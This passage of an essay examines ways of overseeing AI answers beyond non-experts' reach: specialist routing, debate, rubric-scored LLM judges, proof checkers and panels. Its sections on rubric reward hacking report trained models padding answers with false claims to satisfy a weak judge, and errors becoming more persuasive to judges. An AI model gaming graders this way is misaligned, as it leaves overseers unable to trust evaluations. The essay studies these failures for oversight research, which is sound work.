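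None of these experiments tested specialists judging work outside their field with an assistant's help, which is the case that matters most for a pool of specialists. A cardiologist checking a contract, for example, may be more careful than a crowd worker and better at reading dense documents, but she may also overestimate her ability to notice what she is missing.

A developer with access to specialists can use the AI's confidence to decide which answers to send them. In the DeepMind data, the uncertain sentences were 15% of the total and contained 47% of the AI's errors. The developer could also send an answer to a specialist when a layperson objects to it, instead of letting the objection overturn it. In the first study from *Confirmation bias*, about 41% of the answers that people rejected were wrong, compared with 25% of all answers, so an objection was some evidence of an error even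 though people's final verdicts were worse than the model's.

### Letting two AIs argue

Debate is meant to raise problems that a layperson would miss. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. If one AI defends the plan for the patient with depression, the other has a strong incentive to bring up the bleeding risk. The rater then only has to check that objection, which is easier than thinking of it.

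*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes early experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) in which debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text themselves, so part of the benefit came from debaters quoting the relevant passages. A layperson judging a specialist's work faces a different problem, because they can read the textbook and still not understand it.

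The single adviser in these comparisons is also a weak baseline, because the researchers assign it the wrong answer half of the time. Real models are right more than half of the time and usually argue for the answer they would have given anyway. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' errors in the 2023 experiment to a human adviser obscuring the relevant evidence.

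Two later trials used questions closer to the ones a rater would face. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser. When people started with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of their final answers were still right.

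In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose scientific and technical topics that few people know about, such as mirror life, and picked judges so that about half began with a false belief. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consulting a single adviser. The rise is statistically significant, but the debate group's starting accuracy was unusually low. The percentages imply that this group had about 92 judges, so its final 57.6% is within the range expected from random guessing.

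Judges who reported at least 75% confidence after the debate were right 74% of the time, so a developer could keep those verdicts and send the others to a specialist. Weighted votes from small groups were right 65.3% of the time. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

Debate did not help raters in the DeepMind study. Those who saw the AI's full case for each verdict scored 64.9% on the uncertain sentences, slightly below raters who saw nothing from the AI. They didn't over-rely on the AI, but they may have ignored it because they had twice as much text to read as any other group. The AI also had no training in arguing both sides.

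The most useful comparison would be between a debate and a capable model that argues for its own answer. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published trial in which human judges had done better with any oversight method than with a modern model arguing for its answer, and neither of the two later trials includes this comparison. Elasky and colleagues made it with AI judges, on programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic, which could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong answers. A single critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. In the other two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked answers much less itself when it had a critic.

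## Can a specialist's judgement be written down and applied by an AI judge?

Most of the methods so far take a specialist's time for every answer she judges. A developer could instead ask her to list what a good answer should contain (a rubric) and have a language model (an LLM judge) check answers against it.

### From a rubric to a score

The method has four steps:

1. A specialist reads a question and lists what a good answer should include and which errors it should avoid.
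2. She gives each criterion a weight, which is negative for errors.
3. The LLM judge reads an answer and decides, criterion by criterion, whether it applies.
4. A program adds up the weights of the criteria that apply and divides by the sum of the positive weights.

In symbols, if wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 when the criterion applies and 0 otherwise, the score is

Σwᵢsᵢ / Σ(positive wᵢ),

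with anything below zero counted as zero. Developers can report the score as a test result, or use it in training as the reward, in place of a reward model's score.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents for a full correction. The reference answer is to give only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast can cause complications.

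The table applies a shortened form of their rubric to two invented answers. The first answer says to give about 150 mEq, because a full correction at once would be risky. The second works through the formula carefully and then says to give all 780 mEq.

| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Long, dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | 5 not earned | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | not earned |
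| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | 4 | not earned |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 3 | not earned | 3, if the judge is lenient |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | not earned | 3 |
| Notes how severe the acidosis is | 2 | not earned | 2 |
| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | no penalty | −1 |
| Score out of 22 | | 9 (41%) | 12 (55%), or 9 with a strict judge |

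The dangerous answer scores higher than the other answer with a lenient judge and the same with a strict one. The training runs used different weights, which penalise the last error more. Under those weights, the dangerous answer scores 51% to the other's 49% with a lenient judge, and 38% to 49% with a strict one. GPT-4o wrote this rubric from the reference answer, and a doctor would probably have given the dose far more weight.

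### How much specialist time it saves

HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, is the best-known use of rubrics in evaluation. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and a language model applies them to any answer a developer wants to test. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reused HealthBench's criteria to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, with a median of 12 criteria per summary.

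Rubrics save specialists the most time in training. Gunjal and colleagues had their model write 16 answers to each question. One pass through 3,500 questions would produce 56,000 answers, and a specialist who spent ten minutes on each would need about 9,300 hours to judge them. If she instead spent an hour writing a rubric for each question, she would need 3,500 hours, and the rubrics could be reused for later passes and models.

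In one experiment they trained the same small model on HealthBench questions with different rewards, then tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench questions:

| What the LLM judge had to go by in training | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
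| A rubric written by AI from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The last two are too close to rank with confidence. If they are equal, a specialist could write one good answer and have a language model write the rubric, which might be quicker. She would still have to supply the knowledge, since the AI did worse without the reference answer.

The gains may be inflated, because Gunjal and colleagues used the same small model, GPT-4o mini, as the judge in both training and the HealthBench test. A model that had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes would have scored well on both. Training on rubrics also raised scores on multiple-choice science questions, where a judge's leniency matters much less, but those gains were smaller.

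A rubric for one question doesn't help with the next question a user asks. A developer can instead write general criteria, such as "contains correct information", but the judge must then work out what is correct, and these criteria did worse as rewards than question-specific rubrics. People also seem to find general criteria harder to apply. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), raters of medical consultations agreed closely on total scores from case-specific rubrics, but less consistently on a general-purpose scale.

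### What the judge gains from the list

Rubrics should help most with omissions, which are hard to notice without knowing what is missing. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three language model judges whether answers to patients left out anything important, without giving them a clinician's list for the question. The judges scored a random complete answer above a random incomplete one with a probability between 0.49 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.5. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time.

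One of these answers was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the judge's output called for advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. Both additions sound sensible, so part of the disagreement is about what counts as essential. But in about half to three-quarters of the cases where a judge passed an answer that clinicians had found incomplete, the judge's output showed no sign of their concern. The judges were two open models and GPT-5 Mini, all much weaker than the best current models.

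With a clinician's list, the judge only has to look for the warning, which is much easier than thinking of it. A rubric can also have several authors, so that none of them has to judge the whole plan. For the patient taking an SSRI and an anticoagulant, a psychiatrist and a cardiologist could each write criteria for their own drug, and a pharmacist could add "warns that the combination raises the risk of bleeding".

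AI judges are already fairly good at applying single criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models with human graders using F1, a score that penalises both missed items and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect match. The models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, about the same as human graders score against each other. Physicians also disagree over criteria when an answer is vague. *ClinConsensus* (2026) found that many of the hard cases were plausible answers that only implied when to seek emergency care or what follow-up was needed.

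Written guidance doesn't always convey enough of the specialist's knowledge, though. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave language models the full guidelines that experts had followed when labelling texts in finance, law and biomedicine. The models matched the experts' labels 63% to 69% of the time on average. Even within law, agreement ranged from over 80% on one set of texts to under 50% on another. Asking the models to reason step by step mostly lowered their accuracy. Newer models would probably do better.

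Giving the judge the right document may matter more than using a more capable judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source document had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5, and more capable models did hardly any better than less capable ones. Every judge with the document reached at least 0.775.

In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious case for writing expertise down. They cite decades of research in which simple explicit rules often predicted outcomes better than clinicians' unaided judgement, and argue that experts are most reliable when they follow a structured procedure. On this view, a written standard could be better than the specialist's impression of each answer.

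They interview senior experts about specific AI answers and ask what led to each verdict. Staff turn the interviews into standards, other experts label examples by those standards, and engineers adjust an AI judge until it reproduces the labels. In a test on AI answers about the news, the judge reached an F1 of 0.81 for classifying cited sources and 0.86 for deciding whether answers were neutral. Its agreement with experts on which sources were bad had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for two AI coding agents that devised their own standards.

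That comparison is unfair, because the agents never saw the experts' definition of a bad source and had to guess it. A better test would give them the definition and leave out the interviews. Telling a commercial website from a scholarly one is also much easier than judging the dose of a heart drug. The paper reports no results yet for factual accuracy.

All the authors are affiliated with Forum AI, which builds evaluations of this kind, and the paper's list of test topics includes room for customers' own topics. The authors' argument that companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework" also applies to this paper.

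### Does an AI judge think like a specialist?

An early study suggested that AI judges agree more with laypeople than with specialists. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues asked ten dietitians, ten clinical psychologists and GPT-4 to choose between pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in each field. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and psychologists 72%. Laypeople, judging the same answers, agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields.

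Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with laypeople by four. Four points may be only one question out of 25, so this is weak evidence that the instruction helps. The written reasons are more informative than the agreement scores. GPT-4 tended to favour detail, while some psychologists worried that too much detail could overwhelm a patient. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, a kind of danger that GPT-4 often overlooked.

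*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI, compared a newer AI judge with people who had different depths of knowledge. Both judged long research reports that AI tools had written, mostly in answer to computer science questions. Four of the five human annotators had doctorates and the fifth had a master's degree. The AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how much of a rubric each report covered, how relevant its paragraphs were, and two aspects of its citations. The overall score was the average of these four measures.

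In the first round, annotators received questions at random, and two of them ranked each set of reports. The two agreed on 55% of the pairs of reports, counting it as a disagreement when one called a tie and the other had a preference. The judge agreed with the annotators 51.6% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

The researchers then varied how well the annotators knew the questions. In the "near-expert" condition, four annotators picked existing questions within or near their field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote questions about topics they knew intimately, often from their own research. Annotators scored each report on measures similar to the judge's. This gave 60 comparisons in the first condition and 75 in the second.

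| Measure | Judge agrees with near-experts | Judge agrees with deep experts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Coverage of the expected points | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citations that support their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims that have full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

The gap in the overall score is 8 points, with a standard error of about 8, so it could easily be due to chance. The true uncertainty is larger because each question supplied three comparisons. The second condition also added an annotator and replaced one of the AI tools. On relevance the difference was reversed, and the judge was closer to the deep experts.

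A follow-up looked at 151 passages where the judge and an annotator disagreed about relevance. Annotators saw the judge's reasoning where it was available, and could keep their verdict, switch to the judge's or call the disagreement subjective. They kept their own verdict about equally often in both conditions, 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched to the judge's verdict more often, while deep experts more often called the disagreement subjective. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the passages as independent, although they came from 20 reports and at most five people.

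Hwang and colleagues conclude that an AI judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but can't yet match a deep expert. That is plausible, but only one person judged each deep-expert question. The AI judge may have missed things only a specialist would know, or the specialists may have had expectations that a colleague would not share. A second specialist on each question could have shown which was the case.

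AI also wrote the rubrics, so the study doesn't show how well a judge does with a specialist's own criteria. The question writers could have written rubrics too, and comparing the judge's verdicts with and without those rubrics would test the method directly. In a separate comparison, annotators working near their field preferred the study's AI-written rubrics to human-written ones. This may be because the AI rubrics were more thorough, or because the annotators and the AI shared an outsider's idea of what mattered.

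Even if AI judges resemble competent outsiders, they are still useful. In the 20-field example, if a judge caught 70% of errors in every field, midway between the human raters' 50% and 90%, it would let through 60 wrong answers per 1,000. That is as many as if half of the answers went to the right specialist. But training against such a judge would favour errors that competent outsiders find convincing. A developer who checked the judge only against near-experts might not notice, because near-experts would tend to be convinced by the same errors.

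### Learning to satisfy the wording

A rubric covers only what its author thought of. One of the science rubrics that Gunjal and colleagues published gives four points for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word seems to be a garbled "emulsifiers", and an answer that pointed this out might score lower than one that accepted the term. Errors to avoid are especially hard to list in advance. When the researchers removed the criteria describing such errors from a set of AI-written rubrics, the trained model's score did not change, possibly because the AI had not foreseen the mistakes that mattered.

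Mahmoud and colleagues studied models trained against rubrics for a long time. With a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, the reward kept rising while ratings from a panel of three stronger judges improved little. Early in training, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the weak judge had newly credited. By the end, it rejected 65%. With a stronger judge in training, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

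Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They credited answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, as the lenient judge did in the bicarbonate example. They also treated implied claims as if the answer had stated them, and accepted text that was merely on the right topic.

A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained medical model to the original on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. Without it, the panel rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

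This is probably because 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depended on whether the answer was true or left something out. The model could score higher by adding material, and its answers became longer and contained more false claims. An automated system wrote these rubrics. HealthBench's physicians did somewhat better, putting about 22.5% of the weight on whether an answer was true or left something out.

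No doctor compared the two models' answers. If AI judges lack medical expertise, their preference for the shorter answers doesn't prove that a specialist would agree, though the rise in false claims in the longer ones makes it likely.

### When judge and model share a blind spot

An AI judge can also miss an error because it would have made the same one. If the judge and the model both wrongly treat an opened medicine ampoule as safe for an hour, the judge will approve the model's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges systematically overrated models weaker than themselves, partly for this reason. They underrated stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark a correct answer wrong.

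A rubric removes this blind spot on the points it covers. A judge can apply the criterion "Says to use the ampoule immediately" without relying on its own belief about whether the advice is right. The blind spot remains for points the rubric omits and for criteria such as "gives accurate safety advice", which the judge must apply using its own beliefs.

Using a judge from another company has limited benefit, since Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. Even a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of the main decision model tested, even at higher reasoning effort.

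### Revising the rubric and checking the judge

Developers can fix some of these problems by changing how they combine scores on the criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that a weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. One alternative is to group criteria and give an answer the group's points only if it meets all of them. If the bicarbonate rubric gave credit for the formula and the calculation only to answers that also recommended a safe dose, the dangerous answer would fall from 55% to 18%. The short, safe answer would keep its 41% if the dose still counted separately.

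Specialists can also revise the criteria. In *MedDialogRubrics* (2026), three experts vote independently on whether to keep each criterion and suggest changes to its wording. A criterion needs two votes to stay. This should catch oddities like the immulcifiers before training starts. Other errors appear only once a model starts exploiting the rubric, so *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's mistakes, while keeping the original requirements. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step so that the list keeps changing.

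None of this reveals an error that neither the rubric's author nor the judge knows about. To find those, a specialist has to read some of the answers herself. She should take a random sample of the ones the judge approved, since the judge will have approved answers whose errors it can't recognize. If 5% of the approved answers in a field are wrong, she needs to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If 1% are wrong, she needs to check about 300. Checking 59 answers in each of 20 fields means 1,180 checks, or just under 200 hours at ten minutes each.

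If she also checks some rejected answers, the developer can correct the judge's scores. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate of a model's accuracy. In the simplest version, suppose the judge approves a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. If it approves a share P of all answers, the model's true accuracy is

(P − f) / (t − f).

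With t at 95%, f at 30% and P at 82%, the true accuracy is 80%. Suppose further training leaves the accuracy at 80% but makes the model's errors more persuasive, so that f rises to 60%. The judge then approves 88% of answers, and a developer who still uses the old f would estimate the accuracy at 89%. The specialist therefore has to repeat her checks after each round of training.

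## What happens where the model is no longer shallower than the specialists?

Most methods so far assume that some specialist knows more than the model about the answer she is judging. By the end of 2026, this assumption no longer held in parts of mathematics and theoretical computer science. In other fields, it still seems to hold for many questions, though not all.

### Where specialists still know more

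On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about two functions of an n × n grid of numbers. Both functions multiply n entries, one from each row and column, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant gives some of the products a minus sign, and the permanent doesn't. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that there is a fast way to compute the determinant using only additions and multiplications. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

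2^(c(log n)^(4/3))

such operations for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Specialists had worked on the problem for more than 40 years.

The specialists probably expected that result, but the next one surprised many of them. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω steps, and nobody knew the smallest possible ω. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that it is 9/4. If a developer had asked those colleagues to grade the answer "9/4" a year earlier and trained a model on their grades, the model would have learned to answer 2 instead.

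Models haven't overtaken mathematicians on everything. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems, but Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that the 372 were less than 10% of the problems it had given the AI. Neither the model nor the specialists had an answer to the rest.

The nonprofit First Proof tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. *Frontier AI Systems Solve up to 9/10 Problems in First Proof Benchmark* (First Proof, 2026) reports that the best system in the October round solved nine of ten problems and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. Each problem's contributor already knew a solution, so someone in the pool still knew at least as much about that problem as the model did. A colleague in the same field who had never worked on the problem might well have known less than the model.

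Most of the medical and legal comparisons described earlier used models from 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about whether a cardiologist, for example, still knows more than the best current model.

### Strong on hard questions, unreliable on easy ones

The definition in the first section gives a model one level of competence per field, which hides a lot of variation within it. A model can solve problems that no specialist can and then fail at something a child could do.

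*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, arranged in families of four close variants. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and related variants, they averaged 85.8%, failing about 19 of the 136 families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

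Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in the year got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam doesn't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. But it does show that laypeople can still contribute in a field where specialists no longer can. A model could identify a rare disease correctly and then miscount the tablets in a photograph of the patient's pillbox, and anybody could catch the miscount.

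### What 45 scientists thought of AI reviews

Peer review is a good test of depth, because finding a real flaw in a new paper usually takes knowledge of the field. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared the human reviews that *Nature* and its sister journals had received for 82 papers with reviews of the same papers by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The models could read each manuscript, its supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web except on the publishers' sites.

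The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms. Forty-five scientists, each matched to papers in their own subfield, spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms from 0 to 2, then judged whether those that were at least marginally significant came with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper. The table gives averages across papers, and its last column counts criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported.

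| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human, but their correct ones were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was statistically significant (p = 0.009), while the other two models were indistinguishable from the top-rated human.

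I don't think this makes GPT-5.2 the better reviewer. The prompt asked the models for at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and averaged almost nine. A reviewer limited to five points will leave out minor ones such as typos. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter bar for the AI and say that averaging by paper removes the asymmetry, but averaging can't correct for the minor criticisms the models left out. In total, the scientists gave full marks to 544 criticisms from the top-rated humans and 259 from GPT-5.2, so an author would have got about twice as much useful criticism from the human.

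In their comments, the scientists complained most often that the AI reviewers lacked knowledge of a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, and a physicist replied that such material stays inside CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place. The models also reported that papers lacked material they in fact contained, including a whole calibration procedure in an air pollution study. The models were good at checking statistics and reading code. One scientist was impressed that an AI reviewer had looked at the code at all, since doing so regularly would take human reviewers too much time.

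A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms. The two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time, on significance 59.9% and on evidence 88.0%. The kappas were much lower, at 0.28, 0.31 and 0.12. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.82, 0.44 and 0.86, because kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same verdict. That is a fair point, but the agreement rate and kappa for correctness still imply that when at least one of the two scientists called a criticism incorrect, both did so only about one time in five, and the AI reviewers' deficit on correctness rests on those verdicts.

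The AI reviewers also repeated each other more than the humans did. When criticisms from two AI reviewers were paired, about 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same thing, compared with about 3% for two humans. Short lists exaggerate this gap, because two lists of four criticisms that share one point match in 1 of 16 pairs, while two lists of nine that share one point match in 1 of 81. Still, three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that a human reviewer did, so replacing the whole human panel would lose many of the points humans raise.

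These models are about a year old. Newer ones may have more knowledge of each field's customs, although Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than Opus 4.5 on an automated version of the test.

### Proof checkers

If no specialist knows more than the model, a developer can still use methods that only require checking the model's work. In mathematics, a program can do most of the checking. Lean, the most widely used proof checker in these cases, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, so nobody needs to be able to find the proof or even follow it.

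Someone still has to check which statement the program has proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero. That mistake is harmless, since Lean would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake is dangerous when it makes the formal theorem easier to prove than the real one, as happened with the first formal version of the Yang–Mills result described earlier.

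Of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so. One paper proves a conjecture from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The papers without code carry a different risk, that the mathematics itself is wrong, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of them over a sign error.

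Reading a statement usually takes far less expertise than proving it, but it can still be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement run to about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. Checking a proof by computer can also be hard. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the same author could compile it only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores.

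Proof checkers also need claims precise enough to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes how much work it takes in Lean to write out steps too obvious to mention on paper, such as the fact that a computer can do some simple bit operations quickly. AI is reducing that work in mathematics, but there is no formal definition of "safe for this patient" that a program could use to check a treatment plan.

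### Experiments and measurements

For claims about the physical world, an experiment can take the place of a proof checker. The specialist has to know how to run a fair test, but she doesn't have to know the result in advance.

A criticism of software is easy to check when the evaluator can run the program. One AI reviewer in the study by Kim and colleagues criticised a chemistry paper because its program would crash on a certain kind of input, and reported having reproduced the crash. A chemist who knows little about numerical methods could check the claim by running the program on that input.

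Testing a model's medical predictions is expensive. Suppose a model recommends a treatment that it predicts will cut the rate of a serious complication from 10% to 8%. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about 3,200 patients in each group. The trial may take years, and it exposes patients to the treatment before anyone knows whether the model is right. A developer can run such trials on a few important claims, but can't use them to score every answer in training because the results would take too long.

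The measurement also has to capture what people care about. A drug that improves a blood test may do nothing for survival, and choosing which outcome to measure takes medical judgement. If the model knows more about that choice than the doctors do, the doctors may pick a measure on which a bad recommendation scores well.

### Specialist panels

A panel can judge an argument that none of its members could have produced. A referee can notice that a step is missing, for example, without knowing how to supply it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes First Proof's spring round, in which two or three expert referees reviewed each of 39 AI solutions without knowing which system had written it. The referees found that the AI often treated routine steps meticulously and skimmed over the hardest ones, sometimes saying that a key claim followed from "standard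 arguments".

The same applies to results nobody had reached before. In November three computer scientists posted a fast method for the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that AI produced the main ideas, and the three scientists then verified and simplified them.

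The five-member Yang–Mills committee (Douglas and colleagues) had a computer check the proof's logic, and compared the proof's definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They also found that OpenAI's submission didn't properly credit the earlier work it built on, which a proof checker would not have detected. None of this required more expertise than the model had in constructing the theory.

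Panels need an argument to read. The researchers who were sure that ω was 2 would have made a bad panel for the answer "9/4" alone, but they could probably check a proof of it. This suggests that developers should ask models for reasons that can be checked one at a time. Such reasons help less when advice rests on an overall impression, such as whether to operate on a frail patient. There, a panel that knows less than the model can find gaps in the reasoning but can't tell whether the conclusion is right.

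They are also slow. First Proof's 30 referees met for two days, or about a day and a half of work per solution. At that rate the 722 manuscripts from October would take more than 1,100 working days, and many are probably harder to check. First Proof now gives wrong solutions negative scores and blank ones zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the test. One system withheld five of its ten solutions. Developers in other fields could copy the rule, since specialists save time when a model reports that it has no answer.

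### Rubrics, complementary labels and routing

Rubrics work less well, because a specialist can only list what she knows. A rubric from early 2026 might have given points for saying that ω is probably 2, which would have trained the model away from the truth. Criteria about the work itself are still useful, though a model can meet all of them and be wrong. One such criterion is whether each cited paper contains the result the answer attributes to it. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

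Complementary labels, in which a specialist rules out the option in her own field, depend on her being right about that field. They fail once the model knows the field better than she does, because the method involves only a verdict and gives her no argument to check.

When no specialist knows more than the model, routing can still find the person best able to check a particular step, who may not be the most eminent person in the field. For the Yang–Mills proof, that meant people who could compare a formal definition with the one physicists use. Routing can also send the easy visual questions to laypeople.

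### How to notice that a field has crossed over

A developer can't detect the crossover by scoring the model against specialists' labels. As with GDPval's graders, even a perfect model can match the labels only as often as the labels are right. A model as good as the specialists, with independent errors, will match them about as often as they match each other. The model's score will level off, and the developer may conclude that the model has stopped improving when the labels have become the limit. A score that stays near the rate at which specialists agree with each other is a warning sign of this problem.

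A better test uses facts that neither side had at the time, such as a later court ruling, a trial result or a proof. The developer records the model's answer and the specialist's correction, waits for the fact, and looks only at the cases where the two disagreed. If they disagree on a share D of the answers, and the facts favour the specialist in a share s of those cases and the model in a share t, her corrections change accuracy by

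D(s − t).

This is the earlier condition for human–AI gains in another form. If a specialist changes 100 answers out of 1,000 and is right about 70 and wrong about 30, she raises accuracy by four percentage points. If she is right about 50, accuracy stays the same, and if she is right about 40, it falls by two points.

Detecting the change takes many cases. With 100 disagreements, the margin of error on the share the specialist gets right is about ten points either way, so a true 55% is hard to distinguish from 50%. Telling them apart takes around 400 disagreements, or 4,000 answers if the two sides disagree on one in ten. Evidence of who was right also arrives late. A court may rule two years after the question came up, by which time the developer will have replaced the model several times. Court rulings cover only the disputes that reach court, which are not typical legal questions.

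First Proof's use of unpublished results suggests a way around the delay. A laboratory that has finished an experiment but not yet published it could let a developer ask the model, and specialists who haven't seen the outcome, the question that the experiment answered. The developer could check their answers the same day. I know of no developer that does this routinely, and laboratories would want assurances that their results won't leak.

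The developer should keep separate counts for different kinds of question. The Nature-family study suggests that models may overtake specialists at checking statistics while still lagging behind them on a field's customs. An overall 50-50 split could come from a specialist who is nearly always right about customs and usually wrong about statistics, and dropping her would lose her useful corrections.

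It is a weaker sign that the model is no longer shallower than the specialists if they increasingly withdraw their corrections after reading its reasons. The model may have become more accurate or just more persuasive, and a developer can tell which only from facts that emerge later.

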